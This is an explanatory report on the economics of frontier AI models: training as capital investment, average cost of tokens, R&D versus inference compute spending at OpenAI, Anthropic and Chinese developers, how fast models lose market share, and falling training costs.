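# Training Costs as Capital Investment and the Falling Cost of AI Inference

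## What does it mean to call training a capital investment?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it. A developer creates the model through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it predicts that data well. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The developer then runs the model to answer people's requests. This is called inference, or serving, and it does not change the weights.

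Models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), AI companies earn money mainly by charging other firms per million tokens for direct access to a model and by selling subscriptions to chatbots and similar products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists a price of $8 per million tokens a customer sends and $40 per million the model writes back. These prices differ from what it costs Anthropic to produce the tokens, and AI companies disclose little about their finances.

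Training and inference both use compute, the work that AI chips do, measured in operations or chip-hours. The word also refers to the capacity to do that work. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that U.S. spending on AI compute rose from about $90 billion in 2024 to about $219 billion in 2025. Because there is almost no data on how this spending is split, they assume that roughly half goes to serving customers and half to research and training.

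### The vocabulary of costs

Development cost is everything a company spends to create a model, including the final training run, the experiments before it, data and staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Economists call this a fixed cost because it doesn't depend on how many tokens the developer goes on to sell. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of output, and for AI the convenient unit is a million tokens.

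A sunk cost is money that no sale or reuse can bring back. Fixed costs are often sunk, but not always. A company that buys chips for a training run can later rent them out or use them to serve customers, and recover part of the price. It cannot recover the electricity and chip-hours that the run consumed, and if the model turns out badly, the company gets nothing for them.

The distinction affects prices. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates the full cost of running AI chips, which includes a share of their purchase price, from the marginal cost, which does not. For an owner who has already bought the chips, the marginal cost is the one that matters. The same reasoning applies to a model. Before training, a developer has to ask whether future sales will cover all costs, including training. Afterwards, selling at any price above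 marginal cost is better than switching the model off, provided the chips have no better use.

A capital asset is something that a firm produces or buys once and uses for more than a year, such as a lorry, a warehouse or an accounting program. Depreciation is the loss of an asset's value over time through wear or obsolescence.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI's was around 30% over the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model, with revenue of about $6 billion and inference compute of about $4 billion. A typical software company's is 60–80%. Some of that gap depends on what counts as a direct cost, because the $4 billion also paid for people who use ChatGPT for free. Press reports they cite put OpenAI's spending on paying users at about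 $4.5 billion for the whole of 2025, on revenue of about $13 billion. Counting only that spending, the margin would be roughly two thirds.

### Three claims inside one argument

A commentary published in August (Fortune, 2026) argued that AI is turning a software business into a capital-intensive industry, citing the $1.1 trillion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have put into AI infrastructure since 2023. Such spending goes mostly into data centres and the chips inside them, which are capital assets on any ordinary definition. It is harder to say whether the model that runs on those chips is also a capital asset.

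Some economists already classify training as capital investment. Korinek and McKelvey treat it as investment in "model capital", extending a 2008 change to the international rules for national accounts that counted research and development as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues likewise include model development in the research spending that adds to a country's investment. These accounting decisions leave open whether money spent on training behaves like money spent on a bridge or a power grid.

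The argument that it does rests on three separate claims:

- Timing: the cost comes before the revenue.
- Durability: the result serves many customers for a long time.
- Cheapness: each extra unit of service costs little to provide.

A large upfront cost, a long useful life, and a low cost per additional unit are separate features, and any one can be absent when the other two are present. A newspaper publisher pays reporters before selling a copy, and each extra copy is cheap, but the edition is nearly worthless by the next morning. A hospital is built before it treats patients and lasts for decades, but each additional patient needs nurses and supplies. A programmer whose first client pays for the work month by month may produce durable software that is cheap to copy without a large upfront cost.

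The timing claim is easy to accept for a single model, since a developer can't sell answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. It fits a whole company less well, because developers train the next model while they sell the current one. If Korinek and McKelvey's even split is about right, research and training use as much compute each year as customers do. Training would then be a large permanent expense as well as an investment in an asset, as dam building would be for a utility that had to start a new dam every year.

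A model is durable in the sense that it does not wear out. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a model's weights do not change with age, so a model from 2024 performs as well now as it did when it was new. Serving one customer does not use the model up for another, either. A model loses value only through obsolescence, as better or cheaper rivals arrive, and how fast that happens has to be measured.

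The claim that inference is cheap has the longest history. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argued early on that high training costs and low running costs push the industry towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. The paper also acknowledged that inference costs are harder to analyse than training costs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reviews research on training costs and inference prices and concludes that it supports a distinction between one-off and recurring costs, but not the idea that AI has no marginal cost.

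The cost of an extra answer does not have to stay low either. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), selling language models has resembled selling software, but that could change if developers put the next hundredfold increase in compute into answering questions instead of into the first, largest stage of training. The marginal cost per customer would rise, and the advantage of having the most customers would shrink, perhaps leaving more room for small companies. There is some sign of this shift. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to refinement after the initial training and to extra compute at the moment of use, when a model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers.

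### Average cost

The three claims meet in a short formula for the average cost of output:

AC = F/Q + c

Here F is the development cost, Q is the number of tokens, in millions, that the developer sells over the model's life, and c is the marginal cost of a million tokens. Xing (2026) breaks down the cost of a token the same way in *AI Token Futures Market*.

Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop and that each million tokens costs $1 to produce. If the developer sells 100 trillion tokens, the development cost works out to $10 per million tokens, and the average cost is $11. At one quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), the development cost falls to $1 per million and the average cost to $2. At ten quadrillion, they fall to 10 cents and $1.10. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company,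 handled about 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026. At that rate, it would handle the smallest of these three volumes in less than a week and the largest in a little over a year.

As volume grows, average cost falls towards c but never below it. Volume also affects which improvements are worth having. If the marginal cost halves to 50 cents, average cost falls from $11 to $10.50 for the developer with the smallest volume, a barely noticeable change, and from $1.10 to 60 cents for the developer with the largest.

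Durability affects Q, which is the daily volume multiplied by the number of days the model stays in use. A developer selling 5 trillion tokens a day reaches a quadrillion after 200 days, at an average cost of $2. If a rival takes its customers after 100 days, the developer has sold half as much and its average cost is $3, even though the model and the chips are the same. Xing's claim that training cost becomes minor in the long run for successful models is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that customers stay long enough.

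The formula leaves out only the claim about timing, because it treats a dollar spent before launch and a dollar earned two years later as equal. Investors value the earlier dollar more. If they want a return of 10% a year, $1 billion spent a year before the first sale has to bring in $1.1 billion on the day sales begin, and more if the money comes later. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, build this into their model of the AI market. In the model, a developer trains an AI model only if the margin on each unit (price minus marginal cost), multiplied by expected lifetime usage with later usage discounted, at least covers the training cost. Without discounting, a developer in the example above that expects to charge $2 per million tokens needs to sell one quadrillion tokens to break even, and one that expects to charge $1.50 needs to sell two quadrillion. The price depends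 a good deal on competition.

### Four older products

Many industries pay first and sell later. Four of them fit the three claims to different degrees.

| Product | Cost before revenue? | Many customers for a long time? | Extra unit cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | Yes, by years | Yes; the official US assumption is 45 years for electric power structures and 30 for wind and solar | Yes for wind and sun; other plants mostly burn fuel for every unit |
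| Film | Yes | Often decades, though sales fall after release | Yes, almost free to stream |
| New drug | Yes, including years of trials | Usually years, until a better drug or cheap copies arrive | Usually, for a pill |
| Packaged software | Yes, though updates add to the cost | For less time; the official US assumption is 3 years | Yes, almost free to copy |

A trained model is closer to a film, a drug formula or a program than to a power station, which is the usual comparison. The power station does resemble the data centre, which has a maximum output and equipment that ages. Xing also notes that tokens, like electricity, can't be stored, so the supplier has to produce them at the moment of use. But the model has no capacity limit of its own, and a developer that wants to serve more people copies the weights onto more chips. Banerjee and Wang accordingly compare the developer to the owner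 of a design. Official statistics group films, drug formulas and programs together. For example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, lists pharmaceutical research with packaged software as intellectual property (BEA 2017).

Designs count as capital too, but they tend to lose value much faster than structures. The BEA depreciates packaged software by 55% of its remaining value each year, and electric power structures by 2.1%. At those rates, $100 of software is worth about $9 after three years, while $100 of power structures is still worth about $81 after ten. According to Poleg's data dashboard, depreciation across the whole economy in 2024 equalled 24.4% of the recorded stock of private intellectual property, 13.7% for equipment and 2.8% for structures.

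The software figure is less certain than it looks, because BEA staff set the three-year life by judgement in 1999, not from resale prices. *Measuring Depreciation of Intangibles* (2024) used the decline in internet searches for software titles to measure obsolescence and estimated a rate of only 13% to 19% a year, though its results for films were close to the official ones. Searches are an indirect guide to earnings, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that depreciation rates are uncertain even for familiar intangible assets.

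Depreciation rates for capital range from 2% to 55% a year, so calling something capital is not very informative without its rate. For AI, this leaves two questions. The first is whether development spending behaves like capital, meaning that a model earns for long enough to repay its cost. The second is how the cost per unit of output changes as developers spread F over more tokens and engineers reduce c.

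## How much does it cost to create a frontier model, and what does the money buy?

In the formula AC = F/Q + c, F is the development cost. Estimates of F for the same model can differ twentyfold, partly because people price the chips differently and partly because they count different amounts of the work done before release.

### Three prices for the same run

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip costs $40,000 installed, including its share of the servers and networking, and has a useful life of four years. Renting one from a cloud company costs $2.50 an hour. These numbers are illustrative. They give three different costs for one run:

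- Purchase price: 100,000 chips at $40,000 each cost $4 billion.
- Depreciation: the run takes up 100 of the chips' 1,460 days of useful life, and 100/1,460 of $4 billion is about $274 million.
- Cloud rental: 100,000 chips running for 2,400 hours make 240 million chip-hours, which cost $600 million at $2.50 each.

A newcomer (or its cloud supplier) has to raise the purchase price of the chips before the run can start. That price overstates the cost of the run itself, because the chips still work afterwards. Depreciation counts only the value that the run uses up, but it depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. Assuming six years instead of four lowers it from $274 million to $183 million.

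Over four years, $40,000 comes to about $1.14 an hour, less than half the rental price. The rest of the rent covers electricity, the building, maintenance, interest, hours when nobody rents the chip, and the cloud company's profit. Electricity is a fairly small part of this. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the whole run costs about $27 million.

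The rental price can be the right measure of training cost even for a developer that owns its chips. If the developer could have rented them out for $2.50 an hour each, training costs it $600 million in lost rent, whatever depreciation its accounts record.

### The growth of training costs up to 2023

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, priced real training runs in all three ways. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. They began with 276 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023 and kept the 41 that were among the ten trained with the most compute when they came out. They gathered 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of hardware. Google doesn't sell its own AI chips, so they estimated the chip costs for its models.

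Their depreciation method assumes that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, about 28% a year, while the method above writes chips off evenly over a fixed life. Under their method, the run in the illustrative example would cost about $353 million on new chips and about $256 million on year-old chips.

By this measure, with electricity added, the cost of the final training run for the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Using rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average but almost the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, so the growth rate is more certain than the cost of any single model. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, was the most expensive publicly announced model in the study, at $40 million for depreciation and energy. Buying the hardware would have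 cost about $800 million. Cottier and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, networking between servers 17% and energy 9%. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the researchers also estimated the cost of experiments and staff. With those included, hardware was 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

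The staff figures are rough because, for most of the models, the researchers had little more than a list of contributors. They assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project and cost about $330,000 a year. Much of that was company shares, and without them staff made up at most a third of the total.

The researchers also assumed an allowance for experiments, based on evidence from a few older models and from Meta. They took total compute to be between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, which raised GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. They left out the cost of training data and data centre buildings.

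### Final runs since 2024

Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $400 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, though all three assumptions are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

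These are rental costs, because OpenAI owned few chips at the time. If GPT-4's rental cost was also about twice its depreciation cost, it was roughly $80 million, and GPT-4.5 cost about five times as much two years later. That is close to the earlier trend, but below what some in the industry expected. Cottier and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

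Often nobody outside the company knows how many chips the training run used or how long it lasted. Researchers then take an estimate of the arithmetic operations in training, divide it by the number a chip performs in an hour to get chip-hours, and multiply those by an hourly rental price.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this method for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed that chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second reach 15–35% of that speed in the first stage of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's low estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would cost between $12 million and $56 million, a more than fourfold range even when the amount of computation is known.

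GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger runs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which implies a lower cost. OpenAI relied more on post-training, the refinement that follows initial training, and by Epoch AI's account had not yet worked out how to spend much more compute on it productively. GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more compute and cost more, because OpenAI ran more experiments.

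Cost estimates for individual 2026 models are scarcer. The better evidence for that year is in financial accounts that AI companies have filed or journalists have obtained, but these accounts cover whole companies.

### Experiments, failures, data and staff

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. GPT-4.5 alone would account for most of that tenth.

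The $5 billion R&D total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute. If it meant three, research compute would be $3 billion and the R&D total $6 billion.

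Denain and Wu found a similar pattern in the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026:

| Company | R&D compute, over a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of all final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

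The remaining 77–90% pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material generated by existing models), tests of ideas that may fail, and models that the company never releases. Chips sit idle more often during this work than during a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The work therefore accounts for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

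The totals are four to ten times the cost of the final runs, compared with the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a single model. Part of the gap is definitional, because a company's R&D budget includes research not tied to a particular model. But the gap also suggests that the cost of a final run is a poor guide to what a company must spend to be able to do one.

Much of this money buys knowledge of what works. A rival can sometimes get that knowledge for less by reading published research or by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Denain and Wu point out that developers behind the frontier should therefore spend less on experiments and devote a larger share of their spending to final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.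 However, MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to establish whether the pattern holds.

Compute is only part of the cost. Sevilla and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in January 2026 that OpenAI had spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025, including staff. The actual figure was $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. The blogger Ed Zitron published these numbers from the company's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. R&D was the largest part of OpenAI's total costs, which rose from $12.48 billion to $34 billion over the same period, Fortune (2026) reported.

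OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion of the $19.18 billion it spent on R&D, most likely for compute. That leaves about $8.6 billion for everything else, including staff, data and other suppliers. Sevilla and colleagues put the company's 2025 stock awards at $6 billion and its average base salary at about $310,000, with benefits adding 40%. They assumed that 60% of staff costs belong to R&D. With an average of 3,500 employees, R&D staff would then have cost about $4.5 billion, a little under a quarter of R&D spending.

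OpenAI's staff share looks lower than the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found for older models, but they counted chip costs as depreciation, while OpenAI pays rent. As a crude correction, halving the Microsoft bill would raise the staff share to about a third.

### Research against serving customers

The same companies also rent compute for inference, or answering customers' requests. To separate research spending from inference spending, Epoch AI combined press reports about Anthropic with the Chinese companies' filings. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. The inference figure is calculated from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion.

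Anthropic has since published its own accounts in a prospectus for a stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, almost four times the $2.334 billion of the first half of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of this went to serving customers. That would be less than $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion.

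| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving as a share of the two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025, Microsoft bill only | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 36% | Zitron |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3 billion | less than a third | Downing |
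| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI |

In every row, research uses more compute than serving customers does. Korinek and McKelvey's even split covers all US spending on AI compute, including spending by firms that only run models, so both findings can be true. Developers probably devote more than half of their compute to research.

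The share for Anthropic is an estimate. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, notes that the expense line covers more than serving customers. Dividing it requires a rule for how to count chips that serve customers at busy hours and run experiments at quiet ones, Claude use by Anthropic's own researchers, and free users. A different rule would change the share, so the apparent fall from 40% in 2025 to under a third may be partly due to a change of method.

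The total is also rising quickly. It was $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic attributed a drop in its margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, which shows how much the cost of renting compute for a run can depend on the contract.

### Charging shared research to one model

Unlike a company's total R&D spending, the cost of one model has no definite value, because much of the research serves several models at once. Sevilla and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to estimate the cost of GPT-5, which used what OpenAI had learned from developing o1 and o3, its first models that reason at length before answering. It is unclear whether the estimate should include part of the cost of o1 and o3, or the cost of failed experiments that changed nothing in the final model but showed researchers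 what to avoid.

A hypothetical developer spends $2 billion on research that models A and B both depend on, $200 million on A's final training run, and $600 million on B's. The total cost of each model depends on how the research spending is divided between them, and no division is uniquely correct.

| Rule for the shared $2 billion | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| Split it equally | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
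| Split it in proportion to the final runs | $0.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Charge it all to the first model, A | $2.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

The company spends $2.8 billion under every rule, but the cost assigned to A varies threefold. No further data would show which row is right, because the research would have cost $2 billion even if the company had built only one of the models. Economists call a shared expense like this a joint cost. If the company later builds C from the same research, the first rule would lower the costs assigned to A and B, long after the money was spent.

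Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. They counted everything the company spent on R&D from then until GPT-5 came out in August, which was about $5 billion. Four months' share of the audited total would be about $6.4 billion. This four-month window leaves out all earlier research and includes work on later models, so the estimate could be too high or too low. They chose this window as a conservative illustration to test whether GPT-5 had earned back its cost.

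Which cost to use depends on the decision. A developer that has finished its research and is deciding whether to start the final run should count only the costs it can still avoid, which are the run, post-training and release. An investor deciding whether to fund the developer for the next three years should count all the spending, including the failures. The investor can avoid dividing R&D among individual models by comparing total R&D with the profit from serving customers across all models, but still has to choose a time lag, because this year's research mostly supports next year's sales. Denain and Wu used a lag of one quarter when they matched spending to models. If a company's R&D bill more than doubles in a year, as OpenAI's did, changing the lag by a few months can change the result by billions of dollars.

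## How long does a trained model keep its value?

A developer can recover the cost of a model only while customers keep paying for it. Weights do not wear out, so a model loses value only when something better or cheaper comes on sale.

### The value of a shrinking income

Suppose that a model earns π dollars in its first month, after the cost of serving customers. Its earnings then shrink at a rate of δ a month, and the owner could earn interest of r a month by putting money elsewhere. The model's value at launch is the sum of everything it will earn, with each later dollar reduced for both shrinkage and interest:

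V = π/(r + δ)

If π is $100 million, r is 1% a month and δ is 10%, the model is worth about $909 million. If δ is 5%, it is worth about $1.67 billion. An asset that earned a steady $100 million a month for 30 years, and then nothing, would be worth about $9.7 billion, more than ten times as much as the model when δ is 10%.

The faster-fading model also earns about 73% of its value in the first year, compared with 12% for the 30-year asset. Its value is much less sensitive to interest rates. Doubling r to 2% a month reduces the model's value by 8% and the 30-year asset's by about half. Delaying launch by three months reduces the model's value by 28%, because rivals keep improving in the meantime, and the 30-year asset's by 3%.

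### Service lives in the data

The best evidence on δ comes from Zhang and colleagues, who reconstructed weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026. They followed 62 frontier model versions, each ranked in the top tenth for ability at launch, and measured from four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt them. Twelve weeks after that starting point, the median version had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after twenty weeks and 96% after a year.

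OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, reached 18% of revenue but fell below 1% within a year of launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% in early 2025 but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

Models last much longer if measured by their retirement dates. Developers typically announce a version's retirement after eleven months, when its share has fallen to a fortieth of its peak, and stop serving it after sixteen months. But a company can keep an old model available at little cost, so the shutdown date is a poor guide to when the model stopped mattering. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o in late 2025, when its main model was GPT-5, which held that position only from 7 August until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

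The rate of decline also depends on what customers use a model for. In programming, which makes up half of the usage that OpenRouter classifies, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. In science it takes 15 weeks, in legal work 22 and in role-play 29. In translation the share didn't decline in the period measured, but customers kept adopting new versions for most of each version's first year, so a decline may come after that period.

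OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably leave sooner than most. Companies with negotiated contracts, which the data don't cover, are likely to move more slowly. The decline may be even faster in developers' own apps, which the data also don't cover, because the developer usually switches everyone to the new model on release day.

### Share against dollars

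A version's share can fall without its revenue falling if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year was earning 8% less than at the start, or 39% less under a different definition of the frontier. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the large developers. If the market had grown only as fast as their revenue, the same versions would have earned 67–78% less.

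The formula uses the decline in dollars, so a model's value depends heavily on how fast its market grows. The table uses the same $100 million first month and 1% interest as before.

| Growth of the market | Fall in revenue over about a year | Implied δ a month | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 27% | $360 million |
| As fast as the largest developers' revenue | 67–78% | 10–14% | $680–910 million |
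| As fast as OpenRouter's revenue | 8–39% | 1–4% | $1.8–5.7 billion |

The middle row is probably the closest to a large developer's position. The bottom row is too high because the formula assumes that sales never stop. A model that lost 8% a year and retired after 16 months would be worth about $1.4 billion. In all three rows, earnings fall in line with revenue. They would fall more slowly if serving a model became cheaper while its price stayed the same.

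### Rivals and successors

Rival releases are so frequent that it is hard to isolate their effect. Zhang and colleagues found that an existing version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, but also by about 21% in the few four-week periods without such a release. The main models of four developers each faced 48 to 74 comparable rival releases over their lives, more than one every two weeks.

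The researchers therefore looked at which models gained the share that older ones lost. As a yardstick, they used versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed, assuming that their appeal stayed constant. On that basis, newer versions from other companies accounted for about four fifths of the average loss of share. The developer's own newer versions accounted for 10–14%, or about a third if customers treat one company's models as close substitutes. Price changes explained almost none of the loss, because developers seldom change the price of a model already on sale.

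The four-fifths figure is based on only 28 versions and depends on how it is measured. With a minimum age of 12 to 45 weeks, it ranges from 76% to 90%, but at 52 weeks it drops to 53%. Rivals are the largest cause in each case.

The same study proposes that a model loses share at a rate equal to customers' sensitivity to ability multiplied by the rate at which competing models improve. Sensitivity is high, since among otherwise similar models an advantage of one standard deviation in ability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. The rule's predictions were close to the measured decline across twelve kinds of use, with translation the clear exception.

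A model also loses value when its developer releases a successor, but the company keeps the revenue from customers who switch to it. The effects of successors and competitors are hard to separate in practice, since competition often prompts a developer to release a successor. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short tenure to competition, noting that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Axios' *AI models' supersonic progress, in 120 slides* (2025) summarised an earlier survey by a venture capital firm, which also found that no developer stayed in the lead for long.

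### Open-weight models and imitation

When an open-weight model matches a closed one, any company with suitable chips can sell the same ability. The State of AI's *Enterprise Strategy* puts open models six to twelve months behind the frontier. Its example is GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, which competes with closed American models on coding at a fraction of the price. It also cautions that benchmark scores are hard to compare and that open models still do visibly worse on tasks unlike those in their training.

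*AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) describes one case with a shorter lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks less than six months after Anthropic released the Claude model. Qwen cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Claude. Selected benchmarks make the cheaper model look better, so the case shows only how soon a substitute can appear for some tasks.

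These lags are long compared with how quickly a frontier model loses share. Six months after launch, the median frontier version on OpenRouter has lost about three quarters of its share, mostly to newer versions from other companies. Open-weight models probably do more to limit what a developer can earn from an older model than to end its time as a leading model. They would matter more if frontier progress slowed. In Zhang and colleagues' model, closed models would keep losing share to improving open-weight ones even if every closed developer stopped making progress.

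Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, can help competitors catch up sooner. The blogger thomaaaskirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that this costs a fraction of the original's training cost, and that users can move to the copy by changing one setting. On this view, a leading developer keeps its customers only by staying ahead, which gets harder when progress slows. The argument is plausible, but the post gives no measurements, and there is no good estimate of how many months distillation takes off a model's useful life. Copying can't begin until the original is on sale, so the original has at least some time without a close copy.

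### Falling replacement cost

A model also loses value when an equally good one becomes cheaper to train. No buyer would pay $1 billion for a model that a competent team could reproduce for $300 million. Training becomes cheaper as chips improve and as researchers find methods that need less computation (algorithmic progress).

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of that progress. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, halving roughly every eight months. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the annual factor was about four. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated about three in *The Price of Progress*. The estimates agree less than their similar values suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues used the price of running models, while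 Epoch AI measured the compute for training them.

If training efficiency triples each year and chip prices stay the same, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $333 million in a year and about $230 million in sixteen months, the typical age at which a model is retired.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where the savings come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

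That is slower than the other estimates, and the experiment's results do not easily extend to frontier models. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o, and small models benefit more from carefully filtered text. Patel and Han also point out that much work on model design has gone into making larger runs possible, which this test does not measure. But the recipes and the text are public, so the savings they found are available to any competitor.

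In September 2026, the AI start-up Magic reported matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading open-weight models, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of about $0.5 million (Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026)). A base model is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every public open-weight base model at predicting text. Magic estimates that a model that good would otherwise cost more than $100 million to train. Magic's costs exclude the research that produced the method, which is usually the larger expense, and the later stages that turn a base model into a product.

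### METR's evidence of an acceleration

Progress in pretraining may have sped up in 2026. Researchers track it with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of OpenAI's models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

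If rivals now improve that much faster, existing models should lose value faster too. But perplexity also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the data do not show directly that training has become cheaper. The change may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the earlier trend was unusually slow, and the recent one will not last.

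Broader measures of ability show no matching break. In a December note, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the gap (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). Customers pay for ability, so an improvement in perplexity makes older models obsolete only once it makes newer models more capable.

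### What outlasts a single version

A developer reuses earlier work when it replaces a model, most simply by keeping the base model and improving the training that follows. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, though their pretraining scores were roughly the same, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the company's products improved a great deal.

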